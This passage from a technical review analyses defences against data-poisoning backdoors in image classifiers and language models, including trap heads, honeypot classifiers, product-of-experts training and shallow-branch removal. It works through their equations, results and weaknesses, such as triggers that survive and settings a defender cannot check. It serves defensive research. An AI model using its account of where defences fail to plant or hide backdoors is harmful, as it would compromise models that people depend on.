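| 10 | 0.74% | 84.01% | 0.0085 |
| 20 | 1.04% | 81.37% | 0.0071 |

At λ₁ = 1, the stem's output was already enough to reconstruct the image roughly, yet the attack worked more than half the time, so a stem can keep the content of an image and still learn much of the backdoor. At λ₁ = 20, the reconstructions were better but clean accuracy fell, probably because reconstruction outweighed classification in the stem's training.

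A real defender would have to choose λ₁ from the last two columns alone. Clean accuracy differs by only 0.31 points between λ₁ = 1 and λ₁ = 10, too little to choose between them, and choosing by it would favour switching reconstruction off. Lower reconstruction error goes with lower attack success up to λ₁ = 10, but a defender can't tell from these results how low the error must be for another data set or trigger. Somewhat reassuringly, the same values of λ₁ and λ₂ worked reasonably well in the main experiments on all three data sets.

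The smoothness term had a smaller effect. With λ₁ at 10, removing the term raised the success rate of the ℓ2-invisible attack from 0.74% to 3.32%, and increasing λ₂ to 1 lowered it to 0.28%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the term discourages the stem from learning fine-grained features, which are common in triggers.

### What a "clean" stem can mean

Wang and colleagues describe the stem as hardly affected by the poisoned examples. However, the reconstruction task suggests that the stem's features still contain information about the trigger. A perfect copy of a triggered image includes the trigger, so a stem that supports perfect copies must keep that information.

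The copies are not perfect, and leaving out a small trigger adds little to the reconstruction error. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the trigger is a white 3 × 3-pixel square on a mid-grey background. Leaving the square out of the copy would add 9 × 0.5² / 1,024, or about 0.002, to the mean squared error of that image. The average error at λ₁ = 10 was 0.0085, so the copy could be reasonably good without the square. Leaving out a faint trigger spread over the whole image might add even less, and the smoothness term also favours leaving out fine detail. Training with reconstruction therefore makes the stem more likely to keep the trigger but may not ensure that it does.

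The classification results show that the stem's features carry information about the trigger, at least for the ℓ2-invisible attack. After the first stage, with reconstruction on and the original head still in place, this attack succeeded 99.96% of the time. The head receives only the stem's features, so it could not have responded to the trigger unless those features differed between a triggered automobile and a clean one. The trap cannot learn a backdoor without this information.

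A stem can therefore be clean only in the narrower sense that a head trained on it with clean examples does not assign triggered images to the target class.

To see how this is possible, suppose the stem outputs only three numbers, which measure airplane features, automobile features and the trigger. A clean automobile gives (0, 1, 0). A stem that has learned the backdoor might turn a triggered automobile into (1, 0, 0), the same output as for an airplane, and no new head could correct this. A stem that is clean in the narrower sense gives (0, 1, 1) for the triggered automobile. The original head has learned to output "airplane" whenever the third number is high. The new head trains only on images in which the third number is 0, so fitting the data never changes the weights that multiply that number. These weights start at random values and shrink under weight decay, a standard penalty on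 large weights, so they have no particular tendency to favour "airplane".

Real features separate less neatly. If a trigger resembles something in ordinary photographs, clean images will also activate the features that respond to it, and the new head may learn to rely on them. This could partly explain why Blend remained above 10% on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues gave a similar explanation for anti-backdoor learning's trouble with Blend.

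Wang and colleagues offer a plot of the stem's features as evidence that the stem is free of the backdoor. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most, to reduce the features to two dimensions. The plot shows clean airplanes, clean automobiles and automobiles with the ℓ2-invisible trigger. The triggered automobiles lie among the airplanes without reconstruction and among the clean automobiles with it.

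This is good evidence that reconstruction changed how the stem processes triggered images, and it supports the narrower meaning of "clean", but it is not evidence that the trigger has disappeared. The original head could separate the triggered automobiles from the clean ones almost perfectly, so the difference between them must lie mostly in directions that the plot leaves out. The plot also covers only two classes and one attack, which the method stops almost completely. A plot for the Trojan watermark would have been a harder test.

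Clean accuracy is separate evidence that the poison can affect the stem. After the head was replaced on CIFAR-10, accuracy was about 80% under both Trojan attacks and between 82.57% and 84.42% under the other eight. With an unpoisoned training set, it was 83.87%. The new head always trained in the same way on clean images, so the shortfall of about four points under the Trojan attacks must come from the stem. Chance is unlikely to explain it, since the standard deviation over three runs with the Trojan watermark was 0.33 points.

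The cause seems to involve reconstruction. When Wang and colleagues left it out, clean accuracy after replacement under the Trojan watermark was 84.26%, compared with about 80% when they included it. They did not test why, but the stem may use some of its limited capacity to record the watermark for the reconstruction head, leaving less for features that help with classification.

If the stem still carries information about the trigger, the replacement head is safe only as long as its training data are clean. If the owner later updates the head on new data from the same untrusted source, it could learn the backdoor again, because the stem already supplies the features it needs.

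### How light is the head?

Wang and colleagues argue that a small clean holdout set is enough to retrain the classification head because the head is light. That description is fair in terms of layer count. They count 13 convolutional layers and one fully connected layer in WRN-16-1, and the head consists of the last two convolutional layers and the fully connected one.

The head contains a much larger share of the weights than this suggests, because the layers become wider towards the top. In the standard design of Zagoruyko and Komodakis, the first convolutional layer of this network has 432 weights. Each of the last two convolutional layers has 64 input channels, 64 output channels and 3 × 3 filters, which requires 64 × 64 × 9 = 36,864 weights. The fully connected layer has 64 × 10 weights and 10 biases. These last three layers, which form the head, have 74,378 in total, or 43% of the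 network's roughly 174,000, excluding the small number in the normalisation layers. Wang and colleagues are right that the stem contains most of the weights, but its share is only 57%.

The head has about 30 weights for each of the 2,500 clean images used to retrain it. In the first stage it mostly learned ordinary classification, from a training set 20 times as large, and the defender discards this along with the backdoor. Under the ℓ2-invisible attack, replacing the head lowered clean accuracy from 89.06% to 83.72%. Leaving out reconstruction while still replacing the head recovered only 1.36 points, so retraining the head accounts for most of the loss.

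In a wider network, the head would hold about the same share of the weights. Zagoruyko and Komodakis report 11 million weights for a network of the same depth and eight times the width. The same three layers would hold about 4.7 million of these, again 43%, so the defender would have to retrain far more weights. The experiments on CIFAR-10 do not show how well 2,500 images would work for that.

Wang and colleagues tested smaller and larger heads against Blend, the ℓ2-invisible attack, Smooth and the Trojan watermark. The table gives averages over these four attacks, with numbers of weights for the standard design:

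| Layers in the head | Weights in the head | Share of the network | Average attack success rate | Average clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 650 | 0.4% | 98.3% | 87.8% |
| 3 | about 74,000 | 43% | 7.1% | 82.9% |
| 5 | about 132,000 | 76% | 5.3% | 75.0% |

A head with only the fully connected layer is small, and the defender can retrain it with little loss of accuracy, but it traps almost none of the backdoor. Wang and colleagues conclude that such a small head cannot hold the whole backdoor. A fully connected layer can only add up the features it receives, so the stem has to detect the trigger. A head with its own convolutional layers can do some of the detection, so the stem can pass on the trigger in a less processed form.

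The five-layer head contains three-quarters of the network's weights, and its poor accuracy shows that 2,500 images are too few to train that much of the network well. Using five layers instead of three cut Blend's success rate from 10.59% to 3.01%, but the Trojan watermark's rose slightly, from 12.66% to 13.83%.

If the remaining success of the watermark came from the two additional layers, replacing them should have reduced it. Part of the backdoor may lie even lower in the stem. The watermark may also make some photographs look more like airplanes to any classifier, even one never trained on poisoned data. Testing the watermarked images on a network trained only on clean data would help distinguish these explanations, but Wang and colleagues do not report such a test.

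Choosing the head size is difficult for the same reason as choosing λ₁. Of the three sizes, the one with the best clean accuracy gives no protection, and the defender cannot see this without the trigger. The defender could plant a known trigger in a copy of the training data and choose the settings that remove it, but those settings might not work against the attacker's trigger. With the same head size and loss weights, the ℓ2-invisible attack almost stopped working, while the Trojan watermark still worked on one image in eight.

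## A honeypot classifier on the lower layers of a language model

Trap and Replace needs trusted examples because the defender has to retrain the head that learned the backdoor. Tang and colleagues avoid needing them by not using the trap for the final prediction. Their trap is a small extra classifier, called the honeypot, which the defender uses only during training to decide which examples the real classifier should learn from.

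The defender fine-tunes a pretrained language model on labelled sentences, some of which may contain a trigger. Because the lowest layers reveal common triggers but little about meaning, Tang and colleagues attach the honeypot, made of one transformer layer and an output layer, to the output of layer 1. The task classifier, or stem, is the complete language model with its own output layer.

### Training the honeypot on easy examples

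For one epoch, the defender warms up the honeypot before the task classifier starts to learn. The usual loss for a classifier is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the example's label. The honeypot uses generalised cross-entropy instead:

L = (1 − p^q) / q,

where q is greater than 0 and at most 1. As q approaches 0, L approaches −log p. At larger values, the gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p^q, which reduces the influence of examples that the honeypot finds hard. Tang and colleagues set q to 0.5, which makes the factor 0.95 for p = 0.9 and 0.32 for p = 0.1.

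A hard example can still have more influence than an easy one. The cross-entropy gradient with respect to the label's score has magnitude 1 − p, which is 0.9 for the hard example and 0.1 for the easy one. Multiplying by p^q reduces the ratio between them from 9 to 3. It shrinks the gradient most on examples that the honeypot gets badly wrong. At p = 0.01, the gradient falls from 0.99 to 0.099, which is about the same as the weighted gradient at p = 0.9.

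Tang and colleagues took this loss from earlier work on training with wrong labels, where it limits the effect of mislabelled examples because they are usually hard to fit. A poisoned sentence is also mislabelled, but its trigger makes it easy to fit from layer 1, so the loss favours it instead. Larger values of q made the honeypot fit poisoned sentences faster and raised its loss on clean ones, but very large values can make training unstable.

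### Ignoring the examples that the honeypot finds easy

After the warm-up, the defender trains both classifiers together and computes a weight for each example:

W = honeypot's loss on the example / task classifier's average loss over the last 100 training steps.

Both losses are ordinary cross-entropy. The task classifier's loss excludes examples with W below 0.1 and counts all others in full.

Suppose the average task loss is 0.6, slightly better than the 0.69 from giving each of two classes a probability of 50%. A negative film review contains the trigger and is labeled "positive". The honeypot gives that label a probability of 98%, so its loss is 0.02. W is then 0.03, and the review doesn't count in training the task classifier. If the honeypot gives an ordinary review's label a probability of 61%, its loss is 0.5 and W is 0.83, so that review does count.

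Dividing by the task loss makes the test for ignoring an example stricter as training lowers that loss. To ignore an example, the honeypot must give its label a probability above 94% when the task loss is 0.6, and above 99% when it is 0.1. The poisoned review above would count again once the task loss fell below 0.2, unless the honeypot had become more confident by then.

Tang and colleagues describe a feedback effect that keeps clean and poisoned examples apart. As the task classifier learns the clean examples, its loss on them falls and their W rises. But if the task loss is averaged over all 3,200 sentences in 100 steps of 32, as the definition suggests, the average is the same for every example at a given moment, and its fall would raise W for poisoned examples too. The honeypot would then have to keep the two groups apart by fitting the poisoned examples more and more closely. In a plot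 of one complete run, the average W of poisoned examples did stay well below that of clean ones.

### Why deleting the honeypot removes nothing

Tang and colleagues write that the honeypot absorbs the backdoor and that the defender can remove the honeypot after training. Removing it makes the model smaller but cannot take a backdoor out of the task classifier, whose predictions never used the honeypot. The defense works only by stopping the task classifier from learning from poisoned examples. If some get through, the task classifier can learn the trigger too, because the layer that feeds the honeypot is also the task classifier's first layer.

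Experiments with shorter warm-ups support this. After 100 or 200 warm-up steps on the SST-2 film reviews, a word trigger still succeeded 100% of the time, even though the honeypot continued to train alongside the task classifier. After 400 steps, the rate was 8.64%. With 32 sentences per step and 5% of them poisoned, 200 steps include about 320 poisoned sentences and 400 steps about 640. If the warm-up is too short, the honeypot may well learn the trigger during the remaining epochs, but by then the task classifier has probably learned it too, and ignoring further poisoned examples does not undo that. On IMDB, a set of longer film reviews, 200 steps were enough.

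### Results with four kinds of trigger

Tang and colleagues tested four triggers: an inserted word, an inserted sentence, a rewrite in biblical style and a rewrite that follows a fixed grammatical pattern. The table shows their results on SST-2 with RoBERTa-base. Of the five rival defences, moderate fitting did best against every trigger. It cuts training short to keep the model from learning the backdoor.

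| Trigger | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, moderate fitting | Attack success, honeypot | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, honeypot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 100% | 16.35% | 6.56% | 94.61% | 93.71% |
| Sentence | 100% | 52.15% | 7.71% | 94.38% | 92.39% |
| Style | 100% | 60.52% | 20.87% | 93.92% | 93.15% |
| Syntax | 100% | 59.11% | 22.90% | 94.49% | 93.34% |

Tang and colleagues point out that the rates for style and syntax are far below the 50% expected from guessing. A more useful comparison is with a model trained only on clean data, because rewriting a review can obscure whether it was favourable. *Two Heads are Better than One* (Graf, Liu and Chen, 2024) reports this baseline for BERT-base, a model similar to RoBERTa-base. After training on clean SST-2 reviews, BERT-base gave the target label to 8.3% of test reviews with a word trigger, 10.9% with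 a sentence trigger, 17.4% with a style trigger and 27.2% with a syntax trigger.

When Tang and colleagues trained BERT-base on poisoned reviews with the honeypot, the corresponding rates were 10.88%, 7.99%, 25.89% and 29.00%. Only the style trigger's rate was more than three points from the baseline. The comparison is rough because the two groups made their own triggers and may have used different target labels, but it suggests that much of the remaining attack success on SST-2 is ordinary misclassification.

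The honeypot seems to have done worse on a set of tweets labelled as offensive or inoffensive. With BERT-base, the style trigger succeeded 29.36% of the time and the syntax trigger 30.10%, while the clean baselines of Graf and colleagues were 0.8% and 3.2%. The target label, which Tang and colleagues chose at random, may explain some of this gap, because a classifier that often misses offensive tweets will call many of them inoffensive with or without a trigger.

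The paper's text sometimes reports better results than its tables. It puts attack success for the style trigger below 15% at every poisoning rate tested. The accompanying table gives 23.95% when the attacker poisons 7.5% of the examples and 28.70% at 12.5%, and the main result at 5% was 20.87%. The defence therefore appears to weaken against this trigger as the poisoning rate rises. Attack success for the word trigger stayed between 6.30% and 7.81%.

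Tang and colleagues also tried the honeypot on images, using a VGG-16 network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. They attached the honeypot after the first pooling layer. Attack success fell from 100% to 8.81% for a faint white square and to 10.81% for a faint black line, and clean accuracy rose by almost one percentage point. Some of the backdoor probably remained, since errors spread evenly across the wrong classes would produce a rate of only about 0.9%.

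### Choosing the layer and the cut-off

With a word trigger, attaching the honeypot to any layer from 0 to 3 kept attack success below 10% on both sets of film reviews. Attack success rose when Tang and colleagues moved the honeypot to layers 4 to 6, where the features also carry more information about the task. They did not repeat this test with the other triggers. Earlier studies they cite found information about syntax in the lower and middle layers, so layer 1 may not be the best place to catch a syntax trigger.

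The cut-off has a larger effect. These results are for RoBERTa-base, also with a word trigger:

| Cut-off | SST-2 attack success | SST-2 clean accuracy | IMDB attack success | IMDB clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 34.57% | 93.57% | 46.32% | 93.37% |
| 0.1 | 6.52% | 93.71% | 5.60% | 93.72% |
| 0.2 | 6.34% | 93.32% | 6.99% | 93.01% |
| 0.4 | 13.42% | 83.54% | 18.56% | 87.34% |
| 0.8 | 30.28% | 67.10% | 34.75% | 63.11% |

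At 0.05, the rule lets some poisoned examples through. At 0.8, the task classifier ignores so many clean examples that it doesn't learn the task well. Attack success also rises at 0.8, probably because the classifier is inaccurate. It gets 32.9% of clean SST-2 reviews wrong, so even without a backdoor it would give the target label to roughly that share of triggered reviews.

A cut-off that is too low is much harder for a defender to notice than one that is too high, which makes clean accuracy collapse. On SST-2, halving the cut-off from 0.1 to 0.05 increased attack success fivefold but changed clean accuracy by only 0.14 points, well within the variation between runs. A cut-off of 0.1 worked on all three text data sets, which is somewhat reassuring for a defender who has to choose one without knowing the trigger.

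### Combining a shallow model with the main one

*From Shortcuts to Triggers* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a similar defence called denoised product of experts. The trap is a shallow model built from the first few layers of a language model, and the stem is a full-sized main model. The defender combines the two models' predictions during training, rather than using the shallow model to select examples.

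Let p be the main model's probabilities for the classes and b the shallow model's. Their joint prediction is

p̂ = softmax(log p + β · log b).

For each class, this multiplies the main model's probability by the shallow model's probability raised to the power β, then rescales the results so they sum to 1. The defender trains both models to reduce the cross-entropy loss of p̂.

Suppose a negative review has the trigger and the false label "positive", and the main model gives "positive" a probability of 10% while the shallow model gives it 98%. With β = 1, the products are 0.10 × 0.98 = 0.098 for "positive" and 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.018 for "negative", so the joint probability of "positive" is 84%. The error that drives the main model's training is then 0.16, compared with 0.90 if the main model were training alone. With β = 2, the error falls below 0.004, and the main model learns almost nothing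 from the review. On a clean review where the shallow model gives each class 50%, the joint prediction is the same as the main model's, so the main model trains as usual.

The shallow model can also increase the main model's error. If the main model assigns the correct label a probability of 0.60 and the shallow model assigns it only 0.10, the joint probability is 0.14, and the main model's error rises from 0.40 to 0.86. Examples with misleading shallow features therefore have more influence on the main model's training. By contrast, the honeypot's all-or-nothing rule never gives an example more than its normal weight.

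After training, the defender discards the shallow model. This changes the prediction, unlike removing the honeypot, because the joint prediction responds to the trigger and the main model's own prediction should not. But the main model is safe only if the shallow model fitted the trigger early enough to keep its error small.

### Dealing with the false labels

Some of the error from a poisoned example still reaches the main model and pushes it towards a false label. Liu and colleagues tried four ways of reducing the damage. R-Drop runs each sentence through the main model twice, with different random parts switched off, and penalises disagreement between the two predictions. They also tried label smoothing, which Trap and Replace uses when the defender retrains the head. Symmetric cross-entropy adds a term that treats the model's own prediction as the truth. Re-weighting reduces the influence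 of examples that the shallow model classifies confidently, much like the honeypot's rule.

The table gives attack success rates on SST-2 with BERT-base. The attacker poisoned 5% of the data for the word and sentence triggers and 20% for the other two attacks. The mixed attack puts one of the three triggers in each poisoned review.

| Trigger | Trained on clean data | No defence | Product of experts alone | With R-Drop | With re-weighting |
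|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 11.18% | 97.81% | 9.98% | 6.14% | 7.02% |
| Sentence | 21.93% | 99.78% | 18.20% | 12.61% | 15.24% |
| Syntax | 25.22% | 95.83% | 29.06% | 23.03% | 14.69% |
| Mixed | 20.61% | 96.84% | 28.35% | 12.65% | 19.96% |

Most of the benefit comes from combining the predictions, and none of the four additions was consistently the best. The additions improved clean accuracy most clearly on AG News, a set of news articles sorted into four topics. With a word trigger, clean accuracy on AG News rose from 89.76% to between 92.83% and 94.87%.

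Liu and colleagues also used the method with R-Drop to turn Llama-2-7B into a classifier. Attacks succeeded between 7.32% and 19.54% of the time on SST-2. On the tweets, the success rate was 0.00% for both the sentence and syntax triggers, although the classifier misclassified about one in five clean tweets.

Several of these rates are lower than those of a model trained on clean data. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the main model also resists misleading changes in meaning that come with a trigger. They do not test whether the model has instead learned to treat the trigger as evidence against the target label, which would protect it from the intended attack even though the trigger still influenced its predictions.

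### Tuning without a trigger to test

Liu and colleagues choose settings without clean data by looking for suspicious examples in the training set. After training, they pick out examples whose labels get a probability of nearly 1 from the shallow model but less than, say, 0.2 from the main model. They use these in place of poisoned test data, and examples with the opposite pattern in place of clean data. A good main model's predictions should differ from the labels in the suspicious set and match those in the other.

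This check can be circular. In a two-class task, a main model that assigns a label a probability below 0.2 must predict the other class. If the defender uses the same model to select the suspicious examples and then tests that model on them, its predictions will differ from every label in the set, however many poisoned examples it has learned elsewhere. The check is informative only if the defender builds the set with one model and tests other models on it, and Liu and colleagues do not make clear whether they did this.

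Graf and colleagues identify a related problem when the data contain several triggers. If the shallow model learns only one, the suspicious set will contain only that trigger, and the defence will look better than it is. They therefore also count the examples the procedure marks as suspicious, because an unusually low count can indicate that the shallow model has missed a trigger.

### A much weaker result on repetition

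Graf and colleagues, including two of the four people who developed denoised product of experts, retested the method in *Two Heads are Better than One*, using SST-2, BERT-base, R-Drop and the same poisoning rates. Attack success rates were 9.3% for the word trigger and 12.5% for the sentence trigger, close to the original results or slightly worse. The syntax trigger succeeded 90.6% of the time, compared with 23.03% in the original paper and 95.6% without a defence. The style trigger, which the original paper did not test, succeeded 85.1% of the time. Graf and colleagues do not explain why the syntax result changed so much, but a defender should not rely on the original figure.

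Nested product of experts replaces the single shallow model with four, and a small gating network sets the weight of each one for each example. Before the main training, the defender inserts their own triggers into a small clean set and trains the shallow models to detect them. On SST-2, this reduced the attack success rate to 40.0% for syntactic triggers and 61.3% for style triggers. On the offensive tweets, the rate was 0.6% for both.

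The preliminary training had very uneven effects. Without it, the syntax trigger's success rate rose from 4.2% to 99.8% on a set of short questions, but was only 12.9% on SST-2. Graf and colleagues suggest that knowledge of one trigger transfers better to some triggers of the same type than to others. The defender's practice triggers were of the same types as the attacker's, though not identical, so these experiments do not show how much the preliminary training would help against a type the defender had not anticipated.

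### Models that write text

Neither the honeypot paper nor *From Shortcuts to Triggers* tests a model that generates text, and Liu and colleagues expect that adapting their method to such models would require substantial changes. *ConfGuard* argues that most existing defences work poorly on generative models because they were designed for classification. A generative model produces its answer piece by piece and has a vast number of possible outputs.

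How much this would hurt a honeypot probably depends on the output the attacker wants. If the trigger always produces the same sentence, a small honeypot network attached to layer 1 could learn to predict that sentence, and its loss on poisoned examples would be low. But if the trigger makes the model answer harmful questions that it would otherwise refuse, every poisoned example has a different answer. The honeypot might recognise the trigger perfectly and still be unable to predict the answer. Its loss would then stay high, and the main model would keep learning from the poisoned examples.

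Some evidence suggests that such backdoors depend on abilities a shallow trap would not have. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied models whose pretraining data contained triggers that switch the output to another language. They identified the ten attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) most involved in processing the trigger, and the ten that most strongly encode the output language. Depending on the model, three to six heads appeared on both lists, or 18% to 43% of the distinct heads. They conclude that the backdoor takes over components the model already uses for language rather than forming a separate circuit.

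The right layer for a trap may also vary. *Plato's Form* (2026) describes a repair method for large language models that leaves the lower layers unchanged, and it cites earlier findings that backdoors lie mostly in the intermediate layers. Those findings are compatible with the probing results, since a lower layer can reveal the trigger while higher layers turn it into an output. *LLM Forensics* (2026) distinguishes features that recognise a trigger, features that carry its effect forward and features that reflect the resulting behaviour. In its tests of language-switching triggers, these roles generalised better than the particular layers where they appeared.

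Some recent defences for generative models use a decoy without a separate trap. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), the defender mixes examples of a second backdoor, with a known trigger, into the training data and later fine-tunes the model to remove that backdoor. This should also weaken the attacker's backdoor if the two share internal mechanisms. In support of this idea, Lin, Yu and colleagues report in *Backdoor Collapse* that when they added known backdoors to a compromised model, its internal representations of the known and unknown backdoors clustered together. These methods need the two backdoors to share parts of the main network, whereas a honeypot works only if the main network never learns the backdoor.

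## A parallel branch that is deleted after training

Tang and colleagues' honeypot takes its features from the first layer of the task classifier, so the two share part of the path from input to prediction. In Trapping and Removing, the trap is a shallow branch with its own path. Zhu and colleagues delete this branch after training, which requires no clean data.

### Two routes to one classifier

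The stem is the original deep network up to its last layer. The shallow branch takes the same image and produces features of the same size. A shared final layer, the classifier, turns the features from either branch into class probabilities, so the network makes two predictions for each image. Training uses their weighted average:

P(x) = w_o · P_o(x) + w_h · P_h(x), with w_o + w_h = 1.

P_o is the prediction of the deep branch and P_h that of the shallow one.

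For convolutional networks, the shallow branch is a short chain of blocks. Each block starts with a 3 × 3 convolution that halves the height and width of its input. A second convolution computes an attention map, which has one number for each position in the image. The block sets negative numbers in the map to zero, then multiplies the features at each position by that position's number. Training can therefore strengthen the features where a trigger appears and suppress those elsewhere.

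The number of blocks depends on how many times the deep network halves the image's height and width. WRN-16-1 does so twice on CIFAR-10, from 32 × 32 positions to 8 × 8, so its shallow branch has two blocks. After the two blocks' convolutions, each output position depends on only 7 × 7 pixels, though the attention step may widen this. An area that small is enough to detect a white square but doesn't help much in recognising an object such as a frog.

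Training lasts 200 epochs. The first is a warm-up that uses only the ordinary classification loss, and each branch learns whatever is easiest to learn. From the second epoch, the defender adds four losses that keep the branches apart. The finished model consists of the deep branch and the shared classifier, so it has the same architecture as an ordinary network.

The shallow and deep branches share a classifier, so the weights that map the shallow branch's features to the target label remain after that branch is deleted. These weights are harmless only if the deep branch does not produce similar features when the input contains the trigger.

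### More weight for the less certain branch

The shallow branch also learns some easy clean images during the warm-up. If it already classifies an image correctly, the combined loss is low and the deep branch learns little from that image. The defender would then lose this knowledge when deleting the shallow branch.

To avoid this, Zhu and colleagues set the weights separately for each image, using the entropy of each branch's prediction:

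H = −Σ p_k log p_k,

where p_k is the probability of class k. Entropy is zero when a branch is certain and, with ten classes, reaches its maximum of log 10, or 2.30, when every class gets 10%. The weight of the deep branch is

w_o = H_o / (H_o + H_h),

and the shallow branch gets the rest. The less certain branch therefore has more weight. When the shallow branch is sure about an easy clean image and the deep branch is not, most of the weight goes to the deep branch, which then has to learn the image itself.

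The interest in entropy comes from an earlier paper by three of the same researchers. *The Victim and The Beneficiary* (2023) reports that, in early epochs, a poisoned network makes confident predictions on poisoned images and less confident ones on clean images, and that entropy separates the two groups better than loss does. Its defence uses a fixed entropy threshold to filter out poisoned images, whereas Trapping and Removing has no threshold and does not filter out any images.

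On a poisoned image, however, the entropy weights weaken the defense. Suppose an image of a frog has a white square and the false label "airplane". After the warm-up, the shallow branch gives "airplane" 99% and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over the other nine classes, so its entropy is about 0.08. The deep branch gives every class 10%, so its entropy is 2.30. The deep branch therefore gets 2.30 / (2.30 + 0.08), or about 97%, of the weight.

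The combined probability of "airplane" is only 13%, compared with about 55% under equal weights. The network therefore still has a large loss on an image that the shallow branch has already learned. If the weights are held fixed during a training step, the gradient for the deep branch's output scores is

w_o p_o / (w_o p_o + w_h p_h)

times the size of its own error, where p_o and p_h are the probabilities that the deep and shallow branches give to the label. This factor is 0.75 with the entropy weights and 0.09 with equal weights. The deep branch therefore gets a push towards "airplane" about eight times as strong as it would under equal weights.

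The product of experts that Liu and colleagues use has the opposite effect, because it shrinks the main model's error when the shallow model is confident. On their own, the entropy weights would pass the backdoor to the part of the network that the defender keeps.

### Four losses to keep the branches apart

The full loss in Trapping and Removing is

L = L_c + L_dpf + α · L_dpp + L_g + L_h.

L_c is the classification loss on the combined prediction. The feature loss, L_dpf, pushes apart the two branches' features for an image. The prediction loss, L_dpp, pushes apart their predictions and is weighted by α.

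The prediction loss is needed as well as the feature loss because very different features can lead to the same prediction. Suppose the features are pairs of numbers and the classifier adds the two numbers to get the score for "airplane". The features (1, 0) and (0, 1) differ in both numbers, but both get a score of 1. The deep branch could therefore satisfy the feature loss completely and still respond to the trigger, which the prediction loss penalises directly.

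The last two losses use prototypes. A branch's prototype for a label is the average of its features, in the previous epoch, over all training images with that label. If S_o(x) and S_h(x) are the features of the deep and shallow branches, and c_o and c_h are their prototypes for the image's label, then

L_g = average of ⟨S_o(x), c_h⟩ + ⟨S_h(x), c_o⟩

L_h = −average of ⟨S_h(x), c_h⟩.

The angle brackets measure how closely two sets of features align. L_g, which can be called the repulsion loss, pushes each branch away from the other's earlier features for the same label. L_h, the anchor loss, rewards the shallow branch for staying close to its own earlier features. Zhu and colleagues didn't anchor the deep branch because they feared this would lower clean accuracy, so the deep branch is easier to move than the shallow one when the two conflict.

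Zhu and colleagues interpret the shallow branch's earlier features as the direction of the backdoor. This is an assumption, because the defender cannot tell which images are poisoned and has to average over all of them. On CIFAR-10, about half of the images labelled "airplane" carry the trigger at a 10% poisoning rate, but only about one in eleven does at 1%. At the lower rate, the average reflects mostly real airplanes unless the shallow branch responds much more strongly to the trigger.

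### How the weights move during training

All four losses apply to every image. When the two branches agree on an image, the prediction loss pushes their predictions apart, so at least one has to change. The defence works if the shallow branch's prediction changes on clean images and the deep branch's changes on poisoned ones.

The shallow branch has learned little about most clean images, and the losses easily drive it to a confident wrong answer on them. Its entropy falls, the deep branch's weight rises to almost 1, and the deep branch learns these images much as it would in an ordinary network.

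The process takes longer for a poisoned image. The deep branch starts with most of the weight, so the classification loss pushes it towards the target label while the prediction loss pushes it away. The conflict makes the deep branch less certain, which at first gives it even more weight. The anchor loss holds the shallow branch at the target label, and the deep branch gradually moves to other labels. As the deep branch becomes more confident in them, its entropy drops below that of the shallow branch and the weights reverse. The shallow branch then determines the combined prediction, which matches the target label, so the classification loss no longer pushes the deep branch towards the backdoor.

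Zhu and colleagues give the final predictions for one image poisoned with the BadNets trigger. The shallow branch wrongly predicted "airplane" with about 99.999% confidence and an entropy of 0.0001. The deep branch predicted "ship", also wrongly, with even higher confidence and an entropy of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵. Although both entropies were tiny, the shallow branch's was many times larger, so that branch received almost all of the weight.

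By the end of training on CIFAR-10, the deep branch had an attack success rate of about 0% and the shallow branch 100%. The second figure is weaker evidence of trapping than it appears, because by then the shallow branch labeled nearly every image "airplane", with or without a trigger. Its clean accuracy was about 10%, the same as always giving one answer on ten equal classes. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the backdoor opened an easy path to the target label and that the losses then pushed clean images down the same path. The shallow branch's high attack success in the first epochs, when it could still distinguish some classes, is better evidence that it had learned the trigger.

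Real airplanes are the hardest clean images for this design because the shallow branch's answer is correct for them, but the losses still push the deep branch to disagree. In the BadNets experiment, the deep branch was less confident than the shallow one on these images, so the deep branch kept most of the weight and classified more of them correctly as training continued.

It did not fully catch up, however. Zhu and colleagues compare accuracy on each CIFAR-10 class after clean training and after poisoned training with their defence. Accuracy on the target class fell from 90.80% to 84.40%, while no other class lost more than 2.8 points. They call the decreases minor. The average over all ten classes fell by only about one point, and the target class accounted for well over half of that.

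### Results against ten attacks

The main experiments used CIFAR-10 with WRN-16-1 and GTSRB with ResNet-18, at a default poisoning rate of 10%. Six of the ten attacks were dirty-label: BadNets, Blend, WaNet, Dynamic, DataFree and DUBA, which hides its trigger in both the pixels and the frequencies of an image. The other four were clean-label: SIG, the label-consistent attack, Narcissus and PCBA. For SIG and the label-consistent attack, Zhu and colleagues poisoned half of the target class. When they poisoned only a tenth of it, SIG succeeded 48.18% of the time and the label-consistent attack 1.78%.

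Trapping and Removing had the highest average clean accuracy and the lowest average attack success rate of the eleven defences on both data sets. On CIFAR-10, its average clean accuracy was 89.40%, compared with 89.78% without a defence. The average attack success rate fell from 93.21% to below 1.16%, the rate for the runner-up, PDB, which plants its own defensive backdoor and needs a trusted tenth of the training data. Attack success rates under Trapping and Removing included 0.00% for BadNets and SIG, 0.01% for Blend, 0.74% for the label-consistent attack, 1.06% for Dynamic and 1.33% for WaNet.

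Further experiments used other combinations of data and network, again starting from random weights:

| Data set and network | Attacks | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, Trapping and Removing | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Trapping and Removing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 10 | 94.50% | 93.44% | 94.54% | 0.44% |
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | 10 | 93.40% | 93.36% | 90.41% | 0.54% |
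| GTSRB, WRN-16-1 | 7 | 96.90% | 96.14% | 91.29% | 0.07% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 5 | 75.04% | 74.36% | 96.18% | 0.01% |

(For CIFAR-100, the paper prints 75.22% as the average clean accuracy without a defence, but the five individual results average 75.04%.)

A few losses were larger than average. For example, ResNet-18 lost 3.54 points of clean accuracy under DUBA on CIFAR-10. The rival method ESTI had a slightly lower average attack success rate with PreActResNet-18 (0.47%), but its clean accuracy fell to 44.23% under SIG.

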